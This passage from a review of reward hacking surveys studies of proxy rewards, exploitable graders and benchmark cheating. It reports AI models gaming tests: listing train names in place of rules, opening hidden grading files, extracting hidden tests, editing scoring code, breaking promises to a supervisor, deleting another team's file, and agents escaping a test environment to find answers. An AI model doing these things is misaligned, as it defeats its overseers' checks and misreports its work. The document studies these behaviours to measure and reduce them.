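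In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of the participants judged states one by one like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate over time. Knowing about the problem didn't always help. Another participant pointed out that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". This participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

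This is weaker evidence against legibility than it may seem. The participants were trying to train a good agent, with a $10 bonus for agents in the top ten, and nobody asked them to look for exploits. Almost all (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn the task without these additions. Their failures show that experts often don't work out which behaviour a reward favours unless they are asked to. A fairer test would give experts a finished reward and ask for the worst behaviour that scores well on it.

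Other results from the study weaken the case for predicting behaviour from the text of a reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the four numbers, leaving out those that obviously favoured staying at the water, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07). With one reward, unchanged between the two settings, agents averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps without hunger at 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

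The participants had run into this problem too. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of those 22, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

### From knowing the weights to predicting the plan

The participant who ranked the four states knew every number in the reward but didn't work out which plan would earn the most reward. Explaining a reward can still be useful, for instance when a robot is learning it from people. Sanneman and Shah argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people who can see the gaps in what the robot has learned will teach it more efficiently. Their later *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compares a broad range of explanation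 techniques.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 non-experts on their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw maps of what it was paying attention to, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group with both did significantly better than the control group. This suggests that splitting the reward into named parts is not enough on its own to make an agent understandable, at least for people new to the field.

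Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested practitioners on something closer to prediction. They used the same hungry-and-thirsty grid and showed 11 people two rewards at a time. They also gave them 12 recorded runs, supposedly ranked by an expert on the task, and asked which reward better fitted the expert's preferences. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward did better at the real task.

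In some rounds, the participants also saw an alignment score for each reward, which measures how closely the reward's ranking of the runs matches the expert's, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, whereas most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on five and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

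| Information shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The two rewards only | 65% |
| Rewards and alignment scores | 93% |
| Rewards, scores and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

With the rewards alone, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and one complained that it was hard "to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". But three made no mistakes, so the rewards contained the necessary information for people who could use it. The study was small, and choosing the better of two rewards is easier than describing an exploit.

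The alignment score helped because calculating it meant adding up the rewards in each run, which most of Booth and colleagues' participants had not done. This is a stronger argument for calculating returns before training than for readable rewards, since a program could compute the same score for a neural network with billions of parameters. The score also depends on which runs the expert has ranked. If none of the 12 includes the exploit, an exploitable reward can still score a perfect 1, and the designer has to go back to reading the reward to work out which run is missing.

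## The case that reading the reward is not enough

A designer trying to work out which run is missing has to imagine behaviour that nobody has recorded, and the text of the reward is of limited help. If exploits depend mainly on the environment and the agent's search, even a perfect understanding of the reward leaves out most of what a designer needs to predict them.

### Nine readable proxies

In the founding experiment, Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine hand-written proxies in four environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for a person with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. All nine were readable. For instance, one epidemic proxy was a weighted sum of the number of infections and the severity of social distancing. The table shows which proxies lowered the true reward as the agent's neural network grew.

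| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | More acceleration |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes, suddenly | More lane changes |
| Traffic | Average velocity replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly | Longer commutes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly | Slower traffic elsewhere |
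| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | More illness |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes, suddenly | Unpopular restrictions |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | Jerkier flying |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | Fewer points |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, gradually | Higher spending |

The study did not measure the last column, which is a judgement about what a careful reader would expect after comparing each proxy with its objective. For every proxy, such a reader could name the feature that training might distort, which is the second grade of prediction, but couldn't tell the five harmful proxies from the other four. For example, too small a penalty on acceleration looks like the same mistake as too small a penalty on lane changes, but only the lane-change proxy did harm.

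The other four proxies may not be safe under more optimization pressure either. The smooth-movement proxy did no harm as networks grew, but it seems to be the one used by the Atari agent whose true reward fell with longer training.

In the insulin task, whether there was a problem at all depended on numbers outside the reward. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true objective was the cost of treatment, which may matter more to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A reader could have guessed that the agent would use more insulin, but the total cost rises only if it uses more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents, and that depends on the simulated patient.

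### The car on the ramp

The car stopped on the highway ramp under the proxy that rewarded average velocity. A designer who thought of this behaviour could have checked in advance whether it would increase the reward. Suppose that cars on the highway drive at 20 metres per second when no car merges, and that all cars, including the merging one, drive at 18 when one does.

| Cars on the highway | Average velocity if the car merges | Average velocity if it stops |
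|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 19.0 |

Stopping scores higher than merging once there are more than nine cars on the highway. The reward function contains neither the number of cars nor the amount by which merging slows them, so the designer also has to know the traffic simulator to predict this. They also have to consider that a car might stop, while they are trying to make traffic flow faster.

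Watching weaker agents wouldn't have helped much, because they showed no sign of the exploit. In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, where the proxy rose sharply and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues found these sizes by training agents rather than predicting them, and they conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, also reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

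In the epidemic example, a reader could have noticed that the proxy ignored political cost and still predicted the wrong behaviour, probably long, harsh restrictions. The larger network instead tightened restrictions early, before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, so it scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest.

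These proxies were not obviously bad measures. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent, both early in training and at its best proxy score. The two rewards mostly rose and fell together, and only the average-velocity proxy on the ramp was negatively correlated with the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* retested the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. Each proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under an ordinary policy, yet optimizing it still produced hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that such a correlation does not limit how far the two rewards can differ in situations the ordinary policy never reaches.

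Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is still useful. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the most closely correlated pairs showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most. But this check requires running an agent, so a designer can't learn the correlation just by reading the reward function.

### Sound rewards in faulty simulators

A flawed proxy at least contains something for a reader to find. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them first-hand. In several, the reward matched the goal and the fault lay in the environment:

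- In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, one team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls, where the seekers couldn't use them.
- In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents were supposed to learn to win small battles. They ran out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's own AI took over and fought competently on their behalf.
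- Researchers trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, or made their fireballs vanish while forming. A policy like this usually fails in the real game.

A reader would have found nothing wrong with these rewards, and no feature that stood out as the one training would distort. So they couldn't have made the second grade of prediction, and could have made the first only in the weak sense of knowing that most simulators have bugs.

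Riverraid had a similar bug. The proxy with the shooting penalty rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. It was one of the four proxies that did no general harm, since larger networks flew better and scored more points. But some agents found a way to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them reward for surviving without shooting.

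Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that faulty rewards and faulty environments are not clearly distinct. The StarCraft researchers changed the rules at the edge of the battlefield, but they could instead have subtracted reward whenever the game's AI took over.

Reading the reward can also work when the reader knows the environment. In another StarCraft experiment, agents earned reward for damaging enemies whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. A designer who knew the game and checked for rewards that could be earned repeatedly would probably have spotted that loop. The example fits the lesson Dharna and colleagues draw from the boat race: "one cannot just analyze the reward function alone".

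A collection of surprising exploits is weak evidence about how often reading the reward fails, because it leaves out the exploits that designers foresaw and removed before training.

### What the agent brings

Different agents can find different exploits of the same reward in the same environment. In one of Dharna and colleagues' cases, OpenAI trained agents to craft items in Minecraft. If an agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item would appear without being crafted, and the reward function counted it as obtained. An agent that had first learned from a wide range of human play learned this exploit, but one that had first learned only from the opening minutes of games, when people reliably craft simple tools, did not.

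A more powerful search can also find exploits in an environment that seemed safe. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. In 40% of runs, it got the reward without leaving the first level. It ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change their appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The reward function checked only appearances. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this exploit. The researchers suspect their agent explored further because it also received a bonus based on a language model's assessment of progress.

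EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Using reinforcement learning to get Qwen 3 models to hack was harder than the group expected. In separate fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to hack from one problem to another much more readily.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how much the starting model's habits matter. The company trained a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest and gave it extra reward for using a particular word, without mentioning the word in the prompt. Each run used a different word:

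| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.6% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.5% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.3% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.2% | More than 100 |

Reading these rewards would have been enough to predict the exact exploit, which is the third grade of prediction, but not when it would begin. "Tuesday" and "midnight" look equally easy to add to a story, but the model initially used one about ten times as often as the other.

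### The same loophole on a harder task

An exploit also becomes more attractive when the honest task gets harder. Many training methods for language models generate several answers to a problem and score each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This score determines how strongly training reinforces the answer.

Suppose a program earns 0.5 if it compiles and 3 more if it passes its tests. A model makes 16 attempts, all of which compile, and one of them cheats to pass. If the other 15 fail, the cheat's relative score is 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the cheat's relative score is 0.9. The reward rule and the loophole are the same in both cases, but training reinforces the cheat more than four times as strongly on the harder problem.

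The experiments by Lyu and colleagues included 12 pairs of runs with the same judge and starting model, where one run used hard mathematics problems and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs, the model came to exploit the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the opposite never happened. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

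This mechanism can make a sensible-looking fix backfire. In another experiment, Prime Intellect gave a model hidden reward for the word "silver" alongside ordinary reward for following writing rules. It then added a rule against any word containing the letter v. The new rule encouraged "silver", even though the word breaks it, because the rule was so hard to obey that the ordinary reward stopped improving. The hidden reward was then the main thing the model could still increase.

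*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a related pattern in 13 finished models, with no further training. Each task, such as searching logs or repairing data, had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available. In one task, the model o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log but copied the answers from an index file in a neighbouring folder. That took two tool calls, compared with about eight for the honest method. Reading the scoring rule would not have revealed the index file.

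The share of runs that used a shortcut went up in every model, including these five:

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

An honest solution typically took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one, which suggests that models turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes long. But the hard version also had tighter time limits, decoys and more hidden checks, so the extra work may not be the only cause. The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be reliable individually, but all 13 models moved in the same direction, which is much better evidence.

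### Simulating when a hack takes over

If onset depends on the model, the problems and the training plan, a forecast has to include all of them. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues used for their forecasts, does this in five steps:

1. Before training, the model attempts every problem many times. SimHack records the share of attempts that are correct, hacks or anything else. These shares are the problem's behavioural state. One problem might start with 20% correct, 1% hacks and 79% other.
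2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the next problems in the training plan and draws random attempts from their shares. For a problem with 1% hacks, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a hack, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance.
3. It scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, as real training does.
4. It updates the shares of every problem, using the rule: new state ∝ α × old state + β. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term β adds new ones, so that a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Both depend on the attempts drawn in step 2.
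5. It repeats this for the whole training plan, then starts again with new random draws. A hundred simulated runs give a range of possible onset times.

The symbol ∝ means that SimHack rescales the results so the shares add up to 1. In practice, the program updates the logarithm of each share relative to "other". Adding 3 to the hacking value in the example raises hacks from 1% to 17%, and adding 5 raises them to 60%. A hack can therefore look rare for a long time and then take over quickly.

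Deng and colleagues chose the values of α and β that gave the highest probability to the behaviour observed in their ten earlier runs. Those runs used a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The forecasts were for a model with 4 billion parameters, under eight training plans, or "recipes", that the simulator hadn't seen. These recipes varied in the order of problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate. The full dataset contains 325 runs under 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

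| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack did better than running each plan five times because onset varies so much between repeated runs. One of the eight plans has an error of zero for both methods, probably because hacking never took over in that plan. When that happens, the study counts the last training step as the onset. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

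The initial hacking rate predicted the order of Prime Intellect's words fairly well because little else varied between the runs, but it can't explain the differences among Deng and colleagues' eight plans, which all start from the same model.

Changing only the order of the problems made a large difference to when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. The reward function was the same throughout, so reading it would have given a designer no reason to expect any of this.

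But SimHack forecasts when a known loophole will take over, not which loopholes exist. Deng and colleagues built both loopholes in their experiments and wrote programs to detect them. One let the model write its own tests, and the other let programs pass if they worked only on the examples in the problem. SimHack would have counted an unnoticed exploit as ordinary behaviour. Lyu and colleagues' predictions likewise covered only known patterns. Someone has to supply the list of loopholes, and reading the reward is one way to start it.

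### How much foresight a designer needs

A designer may need only a partial forecast. Someone who notices that average velocity isn't the same as commute time can reward commute time directly, or record it during training and stop if it rises. Either would have dealt with the car parked on the ramp, even if the designer hadn't imagined that failure. False alarms also do little harm under this approach, because worrying about a harmless proxy often adds just one more measurement.

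*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides some evidence that broad precautions can work. The precautions included checking each step of a task, randomizing intermediate results, protecting the files used for scoring and restricting access to other files. Together, they cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. They required knowing where shortcuts were likely to be, but not predicting which one a particular model would take.

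This reply is strongest when the designer can measure the neglected quantity, but designers often use a proxy because they can't. For such cases, Pan and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector on how often it rated a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. Three detectors reached between 88% and 89% on their best tasks, but each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

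The reply also works less well when several exploits are available. Lyu and colleagues took two runs in which the model had learned to exploit a judge, blocked the pattern it had exploited first, and retrained the model. It then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A designer who foresees one exploit may gain very little time by removing it.

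Finding the remaining flaws takes a lot of work when there are many environments to check. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 flaws in the company's training environments were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them, and a month-long review flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

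## Graders that a language model can read or infer

Unlike the agent in the boat race, a language model working on a coding task can sometimes read the program that scores it, because that program may be in a folder the model can access. Even if it isn't, the model may guess what the program checks, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about software tests and exams. A short, clear grader can therefore be as easy for the model to understand as for the people who wrote it.

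### Four kinds of grader

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of the model's answers and gives a reward to those that pass. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way because it considered learned reward models too easy to hack. Benchmarks use much the same graders to score finished models. There are four common kinds:

| Grader | What it checks | What it leaves open |
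|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer check | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | How the model got the answer |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the right outputs for chosen inputs | What the program does with other inputs |
| Format rule | Whether the answer has the right length or markers, for example | Whether the content is any good |
| Written rubric | Which items on a weighted list appear in the answer, usually according to another language model | Anything that isn't on the list |

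A rubric for medical answers might give 3 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for advising a follow-up visit and 1 for plain language. An answer that meets the first two criteria earns 5/6 of the reward, even if it is rude or long-winded. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores also reflect the mistakes of the model that applies the rubric.

The last column of the table is like the list of features that a reward tree doesn't test. For instance, an exact-answer check accepts a correct answer that the model looked up. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%.

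### A list in place of a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a grader with a gap that is easy to overlook. Their puzzles describe some trains and their cars, and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

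The grader applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether every label comes out right. It doesn't compare the answer with a stored rule, because people can write the same rule in many ways. A model can therefore get every label right by listing the eastbound trains by name, without giving the underlying pattern that the instructions ask for.

To detect the shortcut, the researchers renamed every train and car, left the colours and other attributes alone, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because no train has those names any more. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

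Each model had one attempt at 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 puzzles per tier. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, easy tier | Shortcuts, medium tier | Shortcuts, hard tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
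| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because of the shortcut, the original grader would have ranked GPT-5 Nano well above GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 Nano passed on about 77% of the hard puzzles, 74% by giving a list and 3% by giving a rule, while GPT-5 passed on about 50%.

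Some answers were plain lists. Others were phrased as rules but referred to particular cars by name, so they were still lists. Helff and colleagues find the second kind more worrying and suggest that training may favour hiding the exploit. A more innocent explanation is that the model was trying to phrase its answer as a rule because the instructions ask for one.

Helff and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others took one. In their table, though, OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts despite its RLVR training, and neither did GPT-5 Mini at low effort. They also had to presume which training methods OpenAI used for its models. A better clue is that OLMo-3.1, which had the same training as OLMo-3 for longer, took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none.

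### What a stricter grader changed

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The original grader rewarded one copy, and the grader that changes the names rewarded the other. The researchers scored both copies with both graders throughout training.

In the run that used the original grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart out of a maximum of 10. In the run that used the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero. This was only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the grader.

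The stricter grader is almost as readable as the original, since a person can understand "change the names and check again" in a few seconds. However, it closes only loopholes that depend on names. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes, and this longer list would still pass after the names were changed, without identifying any pattern.

### Pass/fail and graded scores

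Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the list when they can't find the rule, because they would otherwise get no reward. A pass/fail grader creates this situation whenever a task is too hard, since it gives a genuine attempt that is nearly right the same reward as a blank answer.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem with ten unit tests. One attempt uses a shortcut that passes all ten. Of the 15 honest attempts, five pass nine tests, five pass seven and five pass five. The table compares the attempts' relative scores, calculated as before.

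| Attempt | Relative score, pass/fail | Relative score, share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Honest, nine tests | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Honest, seven tests | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Honest, five tests | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Under pass/fail grading, training reinforces only the shortcut. With partial credit, the shortcut still scores highest, but training also reinforces the best honest attempts, which gives the model a way to improve without cheating.

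Partial credit allows exploits that pass/fail grading does not. If half of the tests expect the answer "no", a program that always answers "no" earns half the reward, whereas a pass/fail grader would give it nothing. Scores with no upper limit are even riskier. Suppose the task is to make a program faster. An honest solution doubles its speed, while moving work out of the part the grader times makes it look 50 times faster. If the reward is the measured speed-up, the trick earns 25 times as much as the honest solution. If the grader is pass/fail and requires double the speed, both earn the same reward, but if it requires triple the speed, only the trick passes.

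In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task of this kind. The grader had known flaws, and peralice had raised the target so that the model couldn't reach it easily. Fable did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured, and tailored its solution to the test data. The post gives no comparison with the original target, so the higher target may not have been the cause.

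### When the scoring code is within reach

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on its research-engineering benchmark, RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project to replicate the finding. According to NIST, METR saw models try to raise their scores by methods such as "modifying the tests or scoring code", and they often succeeded.

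Comparing tasks that show the scoring code with tasks that hide it can't establish that visible code causes high rates like these, because the tasks may also differ in difficulty, length, whether the score is graded or pass/fail, and how often the agent can check its progress. Reviewers may also miss more exploits in one group than in the other. A cleaner test would give one model the same tasks twice and change only its access to the scoring code.

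Hiding the code isn't always enough, because some models search for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3. On tasks designed to reveal this behaviour, the models searched for or opened the grader in up to a third of attempts. In one example the researchers selected, a model found a hidden grading file and added code unrelated to its task because the file checked for it.

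### Siding with the grader

Turner argues that a model can learn an exploit without any idea that a grader exists. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training also produces a more general tendency they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

Ordinary tests can't measure this well. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its users act alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't help much, because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs with further training:

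1. They generated thousands of documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks and the users single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what the grader and users prefer, never what AI models do, so that the copies couldn't just imitate an example.
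3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

If the first copy uses double quotation marks on 70% of tasks and the second on 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in favour of the grader. Giving the users the opposite preference matters because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

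The researchers then applied it to four stages of an o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the earliest stage to the latest. The control, which was the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. Of the four sets they examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two had mixed results.

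Another experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
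|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief nearly stopped the model from breaking its promise, but it helps only while the model thinks a grader is checking.

Models that had learned to exploit graders were also more sensitive to them. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

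OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, so these results don't describe the released version. Some feature of the documents may also have favoured the grader, although Højmark and colleagues took care to match them in length and tone. The rise over training is harder to explain that way, because they used the same kinds of document at every stage.

Reward-seeking would make exploits easier to find. A model that works out what a grader is likely to accept could produce a new exploit on its first attempt, whereas the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments exploited patterns it already produced.

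### Publish the grader or hide it

A simple, public grader is easier for people to check, but whatever helps an auditor find a flaw may also help the model find it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks must be secure by design. They used past incidents to draw up a list of eight recurring flaws and a checklist for designers. They also built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for such flaws before anyone relies on the benchmark.

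Developers can hide part of the grader, for example by holding back some unit tests, but a model that can submit work repeatedly may still be able to learn about them. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. In the coding benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), hidden tests added very little to the detection of reward hacking, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

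Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders who can't read the tests can't find the mistakes in them and have to trust the organisation that wrote them.

A designer can compromise by publishing the grader's method and randomizing its details. Helff and colleagues' stricter grader does this by changing the names, so a model gains nothing by listing them, even if it knows they will change. Unit tests can use random inputs in the same way, and a designer can calculate how much protection this gives. A program that is right for 90% of inputs passes five random tests 59% of the time, but passes 50 only 0.5% of the time. Randomized intermediate results were among the precautions that sharply reduced exploits in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

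Randomizing prevents memorization, but it can't add a requirement that the designer forgot. There is also no harm in a model understanding its grader perfectly if the grader rewards exactly what people want. The case for keeping graders secret is therefore strongest for rubrics and format rules, which usually cover only part of what makes an answer good.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, cheating on automatically scored tasks was common. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In a larger study, *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate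 from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under such instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

By December, the press was reporting that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less, as in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more figures from the same test.

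| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
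| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | InternetUA |

These numbers show a large gap between models, but they cover more than grader exploitation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test also counts agents that overstep a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. An average can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others.

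OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, bear on how far cheating has fallen over time. According to the publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. The test was modelled on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to an evaluation. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the incident, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero in one generation.

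The improvement looks smaller on more realistic work. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier Sol model. The flags cover more than cheating, so the two results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also says that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its tests can show.

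Evidence of that problem comes from peralice, who added one line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that a low cheating rate on a recognizable test may partly reflect the model's guess about what the test measures.

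## Capping and saturating rewarded features

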